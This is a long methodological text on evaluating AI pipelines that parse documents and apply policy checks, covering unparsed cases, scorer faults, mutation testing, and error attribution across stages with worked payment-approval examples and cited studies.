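A clinic that sends declined questions to a doctor would strongly prefer Kimi K2.6, even though the two models' accuracy scores are almost equal. Nobody checked whether the model declined the right questions. A model could reach a low error rate by declining easy questions as well as hard ones, which would leave the doctor with most of the work.

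A results table should list declined cases, unparsed cases and technical faults such as timeouts in separate rows. All three leave a payment request undecided, but they need different fixes. After a timeout, the system can try again. An unparsed record needs a change to the format or the output limit, while a declined case, such as a record marked "approver unclear", needs a question to the sender.

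### What medicine does with unreadable scans

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a test gives no clear result. Computed tomography (CT) angiography, for example, produces images of the heart's arteries, but calcium deposits can make parts of the images unreadable. To measure its accuracy, researchers compare its results with those of conventional angiography, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the arteries.

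In 2012, Schuetz and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 26 such studies in the BMJ. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, researchers usually excluded the unreadable segments or counted them all as positive or all as negative, and each choice can make the test look better than it is. Schuetz and colleagues recommended **intention to diagnose**, which counts an unreadable scan as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not.

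In *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) applied each approach to the same 26 studies. Sensitivity is the medical term for recall, and specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate.

| Unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excluded | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
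| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Intention to diagnose | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Ma and colleagues disagree with the recommendation. Excluding unreadable scans gives the right sensitivity and specificity if, among patients with the disease, those scans would have been positive as often as the readable ones, and the same holds among patients without it. In simulations that met this condition, with 10% of scans unreadable, exclusion was off by less than 1%, while intention to diagnose underestimated both figures by about 12%. Exclusion still distorted precision when the proportion of unreadable scans differed between patients with and without the disease.

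The two sides are partly answering different questions. Excluding unreadable scans estimates how accurate a scan is when a doctor can read it, while intention to diagnose estimates how often a patient who goes for a scan receives a correct answer. The second estimate is closer to what a company needs if it has to handle every payment request. The condition that Ma and colleagues rely on is also doubtful for parsers. A parser is more likely to return nothing for a long invoice with handwritten approvals than for a short e-mail, and it would probably also be more likely to misread the invoice if it did return something.

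For the payment system, the usual table of four counts gains a row. Suppose the results for 1,000 requests are:

| | Request violates the policy | Request complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System denies | 72 | 43 |
| System allows | 18 | 817 |
| Unparsed | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

If evaluators exclude the unparsed requests, recall is 72/90, or 0.80, and the false-positive rate is 43/860, or 0.05. If they count those requests as errors, as in an intention-to-diagnose analysis, recall is 72/100, or 0.72, and the false-positive rate is 83/900, or about 0.09.

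No real payment system would have both of those last two values. A system that denied every unparsed request would stop the ten violations, and its recall would be 0.82. A system that allowed them all would have a false-positive rate of 43/900, or just under 0.05. Intention to diagnose combines the worse figure from each case, so it gives a lower limit on performance. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* also describes it as a worst case. Evaluators who know how the system handles unparsed requests, whether by design or through the policy engine's defaults, can also calculate the actual end-to-end figures.

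*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends publishing both the table with the extra row and the conservative figures. The extra row is particularly important in a small test, where the unparsed cases may include every violation, leaving recall undefined for the rest.

### Faults in the evaluator's own parser

Evaluators also need software to read a system's output before they can score it, and that software can fail. In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) tested a small language model that names the type of threat and its severity for each entry in a security log. The scoring program reported that the model identified 0% of the threats correctly on 50 test entries. A more tolerant program gave it 76% on the same outputs.

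The strict program searched for the label `THREAT_TYPE`, but the model wrote "Threat Type". The program ignored capitalization but did not treat a space as an underscore, so it found no threat types and scored every entry as wrong without reporting an error. It did find the label "Severity", which differed only in capitalization. Severity accuracy was 58% with both programs, which shows that the outputs had not changed.

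Garware and Zisad attribute the whole gap of 76 points to the label. But the tolerant program also converted detailed answers, such as a particular kind of database attack, into 13 broad categories before comparing them with the key. Some of the 76% may depend on that conversion, and the severity scores cannot rule this out. A tolerant program can also give credit for wrong answers. The researchers required a keyword for the right category to appear in the answer, but they did not measure how often the program accepted wrong answers.

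The right program depends on what the evaluators want to know. The tolerant one gives a better estimate of what the model understood. But if the company's own software looked for `THREAT_TYPE`, it would also find no threat types, and 0% would be the correct score for the pipeline. Fixing this would take one line of code, while someone who thought the 0% measured the model might replace the model instead.

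A milder form of the fault affected *AusClinBench*. Epstein noticed that some models seemed to get certain questions wrong even when given the relevant rule. Many of their answers were correct but worded differently from the key, such as "the entire limb" instead of `entire_limb`. After Epstein changed nine questions so that models chose from a list, such failures on those questions fell from 107 to 16. The list itself may explain part of the drop, since recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Automatically normalising capitals, underscores and articles would have fixed only 25 of the 107. Most of the others were paraphrases that a person had to judge.

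A few inexpensive tests can catch these faults before anyone publishes a score:

- Run the reference records through the scoring program as though a parser had produced them. Every record should get full marks, and Doulcet and colleagues check their annotations in this way.
- Change one value in each of several reference records and score them again. If the score stays the same, the program is too tolerant.
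- Read the raw output for a sample of the cases that the program marked as wrong or unparsed.
- Keep all the raw outputs, so that a corrected program can score them again without another run of the model.

Garware and Zisad propose a related rule for any category with accuracy below 50%. Evaluators should report how many failures were wrong answers, how many were empty outputs and how many were answers that the scoring program failed to extract. For the threat types, all 50 failures would have been in the last group.

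## Testing the policy check on correct input

A **reference-input test** runs the policy check on the reference records from the answer key and compares its decisions with the reference decisions. No parsing error can reach the check, so any mistake is a policy-check error.

When the policy check receives correct input, a mismatch with the answer key points to a faulty rule only if the key is right. Evaluators should therefore reread the key's entry for each mismatch before anyone edits the rule.

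The result can also differ from b, the share of right decisions on correctly parsed requests. Suppose most parsing errors occur on long invoices with unusual approvals. The misparsed invoices do not count towards b, but the reference-input test includes them, and the policy check may do worse on them.

AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends testing the rules used to check chatbot answers before testing the translation of text into logic. Software generates scenarios from the encoded rules, and a person judges whether each one should be possible. In one example, the policy grants parental leave to full-time employees after 12 months, but a scenario describes an employee who is eligible after three. The reviewer rejects it, which reveals a missing or incorrect rule. Developers then write question-and-answer tests that also cover the translation. The scenarios need no answer key,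 but the reviewer must notice what is wrong with them.

### Encoding faults and application faults

A governance error can come from an **encoding fault**, where the rule in the system differs from the policy, or an **application fault**, where the rule matches the policy but the system does not follow it.

If the check is code, a person can tell a wrongly encoded rule from a fault in how the system ran it by working out what the encoded rule gives for the record. Suppose the system wrongly allows a $12,400 payment with one approver. If the rule file contains a threshold of 100,000, the rule gives "allow", so the encoding is wrong. If the file contains 10,000, the rule gives "deny", so the fault is in how the system ran it. For example, one of the company's servers may still be using last year's rules.

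The person should read the rule in the form the engine runs, because a conversion can change it. Habib and colleagues export their access-control rules to the Policy Machine, reference software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The export language cannot express conditions, so the export keeps them only as comments. A permission that should end when registration closes would never end. The researchers also tested a stricter export that leaves out conditional permissions, so the software denies requests that depend on them.

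Some tests cover only how a system applies its rules. *TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that extracts such rules from documents. The researchers ran 55 access requests through the Policy Machine, and all 55 decisions matched the expected ones. However, they had derived the expected decisions from the extracted rules, so a rule that misstated its source document would also have passed.

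If the check is a language model, the policy text in its prompt takes the place of the encoded rule. When the model makes a wrong decision, a careful reader can decide the same case using only the prompt and the record. If the reader makes the same mistake, the prompt misstates the policy; otherwise, the model misapplied the policy text.

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) gives an example of an application fault. The model caught 11 of 13 known departures from a lender's policy. In one of the two misses, it identified the departure but wrongly marked the rule as compliant because the loan application had already disclosed the departure.

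Repeated runs also help. If a model gives different decisions on the same record and prompt, and the policy allows only one, at least one run contains an application fault. A wrong decision that never changes could have either cause.

Another test is to work out in advance what the policy requires for each case and give the model only that. In *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), a model judged whether 200 chatbot replies followed an organisation's policies. It agreed with human labels 56.5% of the time when given the full policies and 80.5% when given the requirements for each query. Much of its difficulty was therefore working out which requirements applied. Even when given the requirements, it missed 30.4% of the errors people had found.

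### Choosing the test records

An ordinary batch of requests is a weak test of a rule because few amounts fall near the threshold. A $12,400 payment with one approver gets the right decision whether the encoded threshold is $10,000 or $12,000. Evaluators should add records just above and just below each threshold.

They should also test every exception. *EDGEGEN* (2026) describes a rule, extracted by an LLM from an airline policy, that baggage must not exceed the free allowance, although the policy lets passengers take additional bags for $50 each. Language models also have trouble applying exceptions they are given. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of policies written into prompts, errors shifted towards exception rules once the policies contained them. Models often kept their original judgment when an exception applied, and sometimes waived the main rule when the exception did not apply.

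Suppose the company adds two rules to its payment policy. Payments to the tax office need only one approver, and every payment over $50,000 needs three. These rules conflict for a $60,000 tax payment with one approver, so the company has to decide which takes priority. If it chooses the stricter rule, a small test set could look like this:

| Amount | Recipient | Approvers | Reference decision | Purpose |
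| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000.00 | Northgate Printing | 1 | Allow | At the threshold |
| $10,000.01 | Northgate Printing | 1 | Deny | Just above the threshold |
| $10,000.01 | Northgate Printing | 2 | Allow | Enough approvers |
| $12,400 | Northgate Printing | 0 | Deny | No approvers |
| $12,400 | Tax office | 1 | Allow | The exception |
| $12,400 | City council | 1 | Deny | Just outside the exception |
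| $60,000 | Tax office | 1 | Deny | Conflicting rules |

Choosing records this way can also expose gaps in the policy. An $800 payment with no approver breaks none of the written rules, and the Cedar rules given earlier would allow it. The phrase "second approver" suggests the company expects at least one approval for every payment, but the policy does not say so. The finance director has to settle this before the record can have a reference decision.

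Evaluators should report results on these records separately from results on ordinary requests. A rule that wrongly denies payments of exactly $10,000 fails one of the seven records, or 14%, but might affect only one payment in a thousand.

### Altering the rule on purpose

A check may pass every test because it is correct or because the tests are too easy. **Mutation testing** distinguishes these cases by introducing small errors into a correct rule and counting how many the tests detect. The method comes from software testing, according to *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023). In *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013), each altered access policy contains one error, such as a prohibition in place of a permission.

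The table applies this to the original payment rule, which denies payments over $10,000 that have fewer than two approvers. The ordinary records are $800 with one approver, $12,400 with one and $15,000 with two. The boundary records are the top three in the test set above. A set catches an altered rule if the rule changes the decision on at least one record.

| Altered rule | Ordinary records | Boundary records |
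| --- | --- | --- |
| Applies from $10,000 instead of above it | Missed | Caught |
| Threshold of $12,000 | Missed | Caught |
| Threshold of $100,000 | Caught | Caught |
| Three approvers required | Caught | Caught |
| Denies if either condition holds, instead of both | Caught | Caught |
| Denies large payments only if there is exactly one approver | Missed | Missed |

The ordinary records catch three of the six errors and the boundary records catch five. The remaining error would let a $12,400 payment through without an approver, so the test set needs a record with no approver. Evaluators should not count alterations that leave the check's results unchanged, because no record can catch them. For example, "at most one approver" means the same as "fewer than two".

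Habib and colleagues used the method to test automatic checks rather than test records. *TEXT2NGAC* turns sentences into a graph of permissions and prohibitions and runs five structural checks on it. The researchers planted 918 errors of eight kinds. On two of their four document collections, an early version of the checks missed all 60 invented permissions because it looked for rules to match each sentence and never examined rules without a source sentence. After the researchers required every rule to include a reference to its source sentence, the checks caught 915 of the 918 errors.

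That figure overstates how well the checks would catch real mistakes, because the researchers had designed each kind of error to trigger a particular check. They therefore added four kinds based on mistakes their system had made. The checks caught 97% to 99% of the errors of three kinds but only 9.2% of the fourth, the over-broad permissions described earlier.

A simple comparison with the original text worked much better. It flagged a permission if the source sentence named something narrower than the resource in the rule. It found 114 of the 120 over-broad permissions and sent 2.3% to 5.3% of the correct ones to a person for review.

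The payment policy could have the same problem if someone encoded the tax-office exception as an exception for all public bodies. In the test set above, only the city council record would reveal it.

### Defects in rules that a model wrote

Some faults in a policy check can be found before running any test records. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into checks on an AI agent's tool calls. An LLM reads the policy five times and proposes candidate rules. A fixed program then compares each candidate with the available tools and the inputs they accept, and repairs or rejects any that cannot work. The compiler uses the candidates that appear in a majority of the readings.

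The researchers compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Cao audited. The program found these defects:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the user's confirmation for a mere look-up | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an input that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
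| No available tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool without good reason | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

One retail candidate, for example, blocked all tools, including the two that log customers in, until the customer had logged in. The payment system would have the same defect if a rule blocked requests for a second approval until the payment had two approvers.

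The percentages are shares of candidates, not of distinct rules. The model read each policy five times, so the same mistake could count up to five times. In another experiment, the compiler ran without any of the program's checks or the majority vote. It produced 14 finished airline rules, eight of which could not work, and five finished retail rules, three of which could not work. With everything switched on, it produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, all of which could work.

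These checks were still needed with a stronger model. One of a frontier model's rules for the airline required a login, which would have blocked every tool call because the airline system had no login tool.

#### Replaying old conversations

A rule can work as written, pass all the structural checks and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues found such a rule in a third policy, for a telecom company, which told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending a payment request while a bill was overdue, which is when an agent should send one.

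The researchers found the error by replaying old conversations in which the agent had worked without any rules. They looked only at conversations where the agent had completed its task, assuming that most of the calls in them were legitimate. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition, applied to a tool that restores a suspended phone line, would have refused none of 44 calls. The researchers therefore recommend repairing the link between a rule and a particular tool instead of deleting the whole rule.

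A company could replay its past payments in the same way, without building an answer key. The replay finds rules that refuse too much, but a rule that never refuses anything would pass. Another limit is that a completed task can contain a call that the policy forbids. Yu and colleagues flag a tool's rule if it refuses at least 90% of the calls, a threshold they chose with the telecom rule in mind. No airline or retail rule reached it, so the telecom case is the only evidence that the replay catches real defects.

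#### A misreading in the reference rules

Yu and colleagues also compared the compiled rules with a hand-written set. In the airline conversations, the hand-written rules refused all 228 calls that the compiled rules refused. Both sets contained the same mistake, however, so the compiled rules' apparent perfect precision was misleading. Under the policy, basic economy flights cannot be modified, and both sets therefore blocked every use of the tool that updates flights. But the policy does let these passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights. The researchers checked 43 of the refusals against the full policy and found four that were wrong for this reason.

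A second encoding of the policy is therefore a poor source of reference decisions. People should decide the correct outcome for each test case from the policy text, including any clauses that qualify the main rule.

### A clearer policy or a better way to apply it

When a language model makes governance errors, a company can rewrite the policy more clearly or let a program apply it. Malik and colleagues compared the two approaches for PolicyGuard, in which a solver applies the rules to a model's answers about a contract. They used 95 company guidelines and five non-disclosure agreements, with GPT-4.1 throughout.

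| Version | Accuracy in a single run | Right in all ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model decides from the original policy | 76.1% | 69.1% |
| Model decides from the policy and a more precise version of each rule | 84.4% | 79.3% |
| Full system with a solver | 93.4% | 92.1% |

The more precise rules added 8.3 points and the full system another 9.0. The full system was also much more consistent, with 97% of its decisions the same in all ten runs. A solver always gives the same result for the same facts, so the remaining variation came from the model's answers about the contract.

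The 9.0 points reflect the combined effect of two changes, because the full system adds the solver and also replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. To isolate the solver's effect, the researchers could have given the model the narrow questions and let it make the final decision itself.

Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because a system that never flagged a violation would score 86.5%, higher than either version in which the model decides. F1 for violations rose from 42.2% with the original policy to 73.7% with the full system. Malik and colleagues do not report F1 for the version with more precise rules, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from each of the two changes.

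The comparison also doesn't test the policy check on reference input, because the model had to read the contracts in every version. The researchers came closer to such a test when they investigated individual errors. In one case, lawyers found that the model had answered every question correctly but the rule combined the answers too broadly. This was an encoding fault, and the team simplified the rule. In another, the question asked whether information had to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure", a restriction that the policy did not contain. The team corrected the question without changing the rule.

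### Clean records and real ones

The main objection to reference-input tests is that they overstate how well a check will work in use, where some of its input is wrong. This can matter a lot in event extraction, where systems find a word that signals an event, such as "quitting", and then identify the details, such as who quit. *The Devil is in the Details* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 116 papers from four conferences. Of the papers that dealt only with identifying the details, 95% tested their systems only on signal words that people had marked.

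Peng and colleagues then tested several models on both kinds of input. When people had marked the signal words, DMBERT had an F1 of 67.2, against 64.3 for BERT+CRF. When the models had found the signal words themselves, the scores were 47.2 and 47.1. The two models were almost equally good at finding signal words, so DMBERT's lead probably shrank because mistakes in those words lowered its score more.

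A test on clean records can hide differences between policy checks in the same way. The forbid and permit versions of the Cedar payment rule would both get a perfect score on complete reference records, although they give different results for the Northgate payment when the amount is missing.

This is a reason to add tests on imperfect records while keeping the clean one. Peng and colleagues recommend reporting both results. They also published a fixed set of machine-found signal words so that researchers could compare models on the same imperfect input. A company can do the same by saving its parser's records and running every version of the policy check on them.

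It can also damage some records deliberately, because a parser's rarer mistakes may not appear in a small sample. The table shows four versions of the Northgate record:

| Record | Right decision | Version that forbids violations | Version that permits compliant payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference: $12,400, one approver | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Predicted by the parser: $1,240, one approver | Deny | Allow | Allow |
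| Damaged: no amount, one approver | Deny or escalate | Allow | Deny |
| Changed case: $12,400, two approvers | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Both versions of the policy check give the wrong result on the parser's record, but the check did not cause the error, because nothing in that record shows that the amount is false. A check can, however, detect the missing amount and refuse the payment. Results on predicted records therefore describe the whole system and should not be counted as governance errors, although together with a parser test they help to show which stage caused which errors.

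The changed case guards against a check that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a check that denied everything would be right about the reference record but wrong about the changed case, in which a second person has approved the payment. *TrustJev* (2026), which describes a system for making decisions based on untrusted evidence, uses pairs of this kind. Some edits should change the decision and others should not, and the system passes only if it decides both cases in a pair correctly.

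Evaluators should determine the correct decision for each damaged record before running the test. Otherwise they may count a sensible deferral as a mistake, as happened in the Santander experiment.

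## Tracing each wrong decision to a stage

Stage scores measure how often the parser and the policy check go wrong, but they don't identify which one caused a particular wrong decision. **First-fault attribution** assigns each error to the earliest stage that went wrong. A **substitution test** replaces one stage's output with its reference version, reruns the rest of the system and measures how the result changes. The two methods can give different numbers for the same system because the first locates where errors began and the second measures the effect of correcting a stage.

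### Forty missed violations

Suppose the payment system handles a batch with 100 violations, all of them payments over $10,000 with one approver. It catches 60 and misses 40. It has two faults. The parser sometimes lists a colleague copied on the e-mail as a second approver, and a programmer has set the threshold at $15,000 instead of $10,000.

| Missed violations | Number | Earliest fault | With the record corrected | With the threshold corrected |
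| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over $15,000, copied colleague listed as approver | 25 | Parsing | Caught | Missed |
| $15,000 or less, record correct | 10 | Policy check | Missed | Caught |
| $15,000 or less, copied colleague listed as approver | 5 | Parsing | Missed | Missed |

In first-fault attribution, an evaluator compares the parser's record of each missed request with the reference record. The evaluator attributes the error to the parser if the two differ and to the policy check if they match. This assigns 30 of the 40 misses to the parser and 10 to the policy check. The method needs only the saved records and the answer key, so the evaluator doesn't have to rerun anything.

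The method can attribute a wrong decision to the parser even when the parser's mistake made no difference. If two of the ten requests with a correct record had a misspelled supplier name instead, the count would change to 32 parsing errors and 8 policy-check errors, although the threshold would still be the only reason the system missed those two. Comparing only the fields that the rule uses prevents this. The method also attributes all five requests with both faults to the parser, although a perfect parser would not recover any of them.

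### Replacing one stage at a time

A substitution test on this system needs four runs, one for each combination of deployed and reference stages. The table shows how many of the 100 violations each combination catches.

| | Deployed check | Reference check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parser's records | 60 | 70 |
| Reference records | 85 | 100 |

The 85 comes from the reference-input test. To get the 70, someone has to apply the policy correctly to each record as the parser wrote it, including any mistakes. Evaluators should not use the reference decisions for the original e-mails, because the check is the last stage and its output would then be right in all 100 cases, however badly the parser had done.

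If the company repairs the parser first, the system catches 25 more violations, and repairing the check then adds 15. If it repairs the check first, the system catches 10 more, and repairing the parser then adds 30. Either way, the system ends up catching 100, but the parser repair adds five more when it comes second, because five requests have both faults and the system catches them only after both repairs.

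The **Shapley value**, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages a stage's contribution over all possible orders. The parser gets (25 + 30) / 2 = 27.5 and the check gets (15 + 10) / 2 = 12.5.

| Figure | Parser | Policy check | What it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from repairing this stage first | 25 | 10 | How many more violations would the system catch if the company repaired only this stage? |
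| Gain from repairing this stage last | 30 | 15 | How many violations would the system still miss if only this stage remained faulty? |
| Shapley value | 27.5 | 12.5 | How can a report divide the 40 misses so that the shares add up? |
| First-fault count | 30 | 10 | In how many misses did the earliest mistake occur here? |

A company choosing its next repair needs the top row and an estimate of how much work each repair would take. Changing a threshold may take an hour and improving the parser a month, so the threshold should come first even though it gains only 10 violations. The Shapley value is less useful for this decision because no repair recovers 27.5 violations. It splits the five shared misses evenly by convention, without evidence that the two stages contributed equally to them. Computing it also takes twice as many runs for each added stage, so three stages need eight combinations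 and ten stages need 1,024.

The totals do not show which repairs each error needs. Suppose the parser records a $15,000 payment with one approver as $14,000, and the coded threshold is $14,500. The system allows the payment, but correcting either the record or the threshold would stop it, so repairing both stages catches no more violations than repairing one. In the totals, cases like this can offset cases that need both repairs, so evaluators should save the result of every request in all four runs. They should also count false alarms in each run, since a repair that catches more violations may also stop more legitimate payments.

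### How Policy Central lost 67 of 127 pairs

Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, traced errors through a system that a US police department is piloting. The system searches the department's written policies for pairs of sections that conflict, repeat each other or cover related ground, but it does not decide cases. For instance, one section requires two hours of refresher training a year and another requires four. As in the payment system, software first turns documents into shorter records and a model then judges them.

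The main version, Screen-Confirm, uses two models from Anthropic. Claude Haiku, the smaller one, rewrites a document as a list of one-sentence requirements. It then screens each section of a second document against that list and flags possible matches. Claude Sonnet checks every flagged pair and confirms or changes its label.

The benchmark has 302 pairs of sections, of which 127 are positive: 26 conflicts, 57 redundancies and 44 pairs that are merely similar. Screen-Confirm labelled 79.5% of the positives correctly when Baker and colleagues gave it each pair, but recall fell to 47.2% when it had to find the pairs itself. For conflicts alone, recall fell from 88.5% to 61.5%.

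Giving the system the pair is an imperfect substitution test. Haiku still had to pick the right requirement out of 16, compared with an average of 614 and a maximum of 13,352 in the full run. Sonnet also read the original text in the easier setting, but read Haiku's one-sentence version in the full run. The 32-point gap therefore includes the effect of any information lost in those sentences, as well as the difficulty of searching.

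The researchers also recorded where each positive pair ended up in the full run:

| | Conflict | Redundancy | Similarity | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text missing from the index | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No requirement extracted | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lost at the screen | 6 | 8 | 17 | 31 |
| Wrong label at the confirm step | 4 | 11 | 14 | 29 |
| Found | 16 | 32 | 12 | 60 |
| Total | 26 | 57 | 44 | 127 |

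Of the 127 pairs, 120 reached the screen (0.945). The screen passed 89 of those (0.742), and Sonnet labelled 60 of the 89 correctly (0.674). Recall is the product of the three rates, 0.945 × 0.742 × 0.674 = 0.472, because each rate is calculated only over the pairs left after the previous step.

This method, first-fault attribution, slightly favours the wrong repair. The screen lost 31 pairs and the confirm step lost 29. A perfect confirm step would recover all 29, but a perfect screen would recover only about 21 of its 31, because those pairs would still have to pass Sonnet's confirm step at its current rate. They may also be harder than average, in which case fewer than 21 would pass.

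The table may also count some losses at the wrong step. Baker and colleagues checked that the index contained the text of each pair, but not that the software had divided the documents in the right places. If a misplaced boundary led Sonnet to the wrong label, the table counts the error at the confirm step.

#### Repairs in sequence

In the first run, 67 of the 127 pairs were lost before reaching the models that compare sections. The ingestion software had three faults: parts of split PDF files overwrote each other, short passages went missing, and batches of text were cut off before Haiku turned all of them into requirements. The researchers fixed these faults and then made two more repairs, repeating the attribution each time.

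| Run | Pairs found | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First run | 33 | 0.260 |
| Ingestion faults fixed | 45 | 0.354 |
| Shorter lists of requirements in each screening call | 57 | 0.449 |
| Sonnet compares the matching passage, not the whole section | 60 | 0.472 |

If each miss is assigned to the first stage that failed, ingestion accounts for 67 of the 94 misses in the first run, or 71%. Fixing ingestion brought about 60 more pairs to the models, but the system found only 12 more. The models had found 33 of the 60 pairs that reached them in the first run, and at that rate the fix would have added more than 30.

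This may be because the recovered text made the lists of requirements longer and harder to screen. The next repair cut the lists from about 6,000 requirements per call to about 1,500 and added another 12 pairs, at about 2.3 times the cost. If that repair had come first, fixing ingestion might have looked much more valuable. Baker and colleagues tried the repairs in only one order, so they couldn't test this.

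The last repair increased the number of redundancies found from 27 to 32, but reduced the number of conflicts found from 17 to 16 and similar pairs from 13 to 12. The two later repairs also increased the number of unrelated pairs the system reported from 12 to 20, out of 175.

#### Multiplying rates from separate tests

A cheaper version of the system, Retrieve-Judge, finds the passages most similar in content to a given passage and has a model judge each pair. The search found the conflicting passage 57.1% of the time, and the judge correctly labelled 73.1% of conflicting pairs when given them. Baker and colleagues multiply these rates to estimate a recall of 41.8% for conflicts.

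Unlike the three rates for Screen-Confirm, these two rates come from separate tests, on 14 conflicts for the search and 26 for the judge. Multiplying them assumes that conflicts that are hard to find are neither harder nor easier to judge than others. The true recall would be higher than the estimate if the same conflicts were hard at both steps, and lower if different conflicts were hard at each. The two rates alone are compatible with any recall from 30.2% to 57.1%.

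Across all three classes, the same method gives a recall of 45.7%. A perfect search would raise it to 65.4%, and a perfect judge to 66.3%. Perfecting either stage would therefore add almost the same amount, 19.7 or 20.6 points, although the paper describes finding the pair as the hard part. Results across eight judge models spread over about 12 points, more than half of what a perfect judge would add, yet the paper reports that changing the judge makes little difference. The best of the eight, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also labelled the benchmark, which probably gave it an advantage.

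#### Limits of the benchmark

All 302 pairs come from one department, and Baker and colleagues developed their repairs on the same pairs they used for testing, so recall on another department's policies could be lower. There are only 26 conflicts, so the 95% confidence interval for the system's recall on them is wide, from about 43% to 78%. Models supplied most of the labels, and people checked only the disputed ones.

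The most serious limitation for tracing errors is that Haiku extracted the claims from which the researchers built the benchmark and also extracts the requirements in the deployed system. If Haiku tends to overlook rules in tables or schedules, those rules are missing from both the benchmark and the system, and nobody counts them as lost. The table attributes only three losses to missing requirements, including "Sworn personnel work ten hours a day, four days a week", which Haiku did not treat as a rule. The true number could be considerably higher.

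### How far errors travel in other systems

In *Beyond Rule-based Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction for Process Model Generation*, Neuberger, Ackermann and Jablonski (2023) ran substitution tests on software that turns written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. The software first finds mentions of people, objects and activities, then groups mentions of the same thing (such as "a claim" and "it"), and finally extracts the relations between them. The table gives the F1 for relations on 45 documents.

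| Input to the relation step | New learned module | Older rule-based module |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct mentions and groups | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Correct mentions, predicted groups | About 0.62 | About 0.60 |
| Predicted mentions and groups | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Grouping errors lower the new module's score by about 0.20, and errors in finding mentions lower it by another 0.31. These figures depend on the order in which the two kinds of error are measured. Reversing the order would require combining predicted mentions with perfect groups, which would be hard to define because nobody can correctly group a mention that the software invented or failed to find.

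The new module's lead also shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01 once it receives real input, much as in the event-extraction study by Peng and colleagues. Part of the drop comes from exact matching. If the software finds "claim" where the answer key has "the claim", every relation involving that mention counts as wrong.

Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, studied how errors spread, without substituting anything. Their benchmark tests AI systems that review scientific papers. To build it, they used language models to sort human reviewers' comments into categories and then decide who was right when a paper's authors disputed a comment. People checked the results for 50 papers. Weighted by the number of words, the models decided 31.4% of disputes wrongly when the categories were correct and 47.5% when they were not.

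The 16-point gap in error rates has a limited effect on the total because only 11% of the text had wrong categories. That text accounted for 15.7% of the errors in the disputes, which is the most that first-fault attribution could assign to the sorting step. Better sorting would probably remove a smaller share. If that 11% had the same error rate as the rest, the overall rate would fall from about 33.2% to 31.4%, which removes only about 5% of the errors.

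Even that may be too high, because confusing comments are probably harder both to sort and to decide. Deng and colleagues note that errors clustered in certain papers, with 48% of papers entirely correct and 18% entirely wrong. Correcting the categories and rerunning the decisions would separate the effect of bad sorting from that of hard papers. The researchers also examined disputes between reviewers, but only two of those had an error at an earlier stage, too few to compare.

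#### A stage score with a blind spot

Bourne, Simbeye and Nockels (2026), in *The Character Error Vector*, applied substitution to software that reads scanned pages. A layout model finds the regions of text, and a recognition model reads the characters in them. The researchers counted how often each character appears in four versions of a page and measured the differences:

| Error | What they compared |
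| --- | --- |
| Layout | The true characters inside the predicted regions with those on the page |
| Recognition | The characters read from the true regions with those on the page |
| Interaction | The characters read from the predicted regions with the true characters inside them |
| Total | The characters read from the predicted regions with those on the page |

Bourne and colleagues tested this on 49 pages of *The Spiritualist*, a Victorian newspaper, and warn that the parts do not add up to the total. For one of the best combinations, the layout model Heron with the recognition model PaddleOCR, they report 0.013 for layout, 0.020 for recognition and 0.012 for interaction, but a total of only 0.009, which is smaller than any of the parts. Missing and spurious characters can cancel out in a character count, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

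The method also failed to detect a serious layout error. Two small layout models drew a few huge boxes around nearly the whole page, across several columns. No characters were missing, so these two models had the lowest layout error of all five, 0.001. With PaddleOCR they also had the lowest total error, 0.006, although the text jumped between columns and was unreadable. With another recognition model, Tesseract, the total rose above 0.11, and nearly all of it was interaction error. A developer who trusted the breakdown would have kept the layout model and looked for the fault elsewhere.

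A payment parser could pass a weak test in the same way. If evaluators checked only that the record included every true approver, a parser that listed every name in the e-mail would get a perfect score. If the extra names led the system to wrongly approve large payments, the errors would seem to come from the policy check.

### Repairs that do not add up

Nushi and colleagues ran substitution tests on the image-captioning program described earlier, using crowd workers to simulate repairs. The workers corrected one component's output, the researchers fed the corrections back into the program, and other workers rated the new captions. The table shows the share of satisfactory captions for 1,000 images.

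| Repair | Satisfactory captions | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8% | |
| Object and activity detector | 68.0% | +10.2 |
| Sentence generator | 59.3% | +1.5 |
| Caption ranker | 73.6% | +15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | +29.1 |

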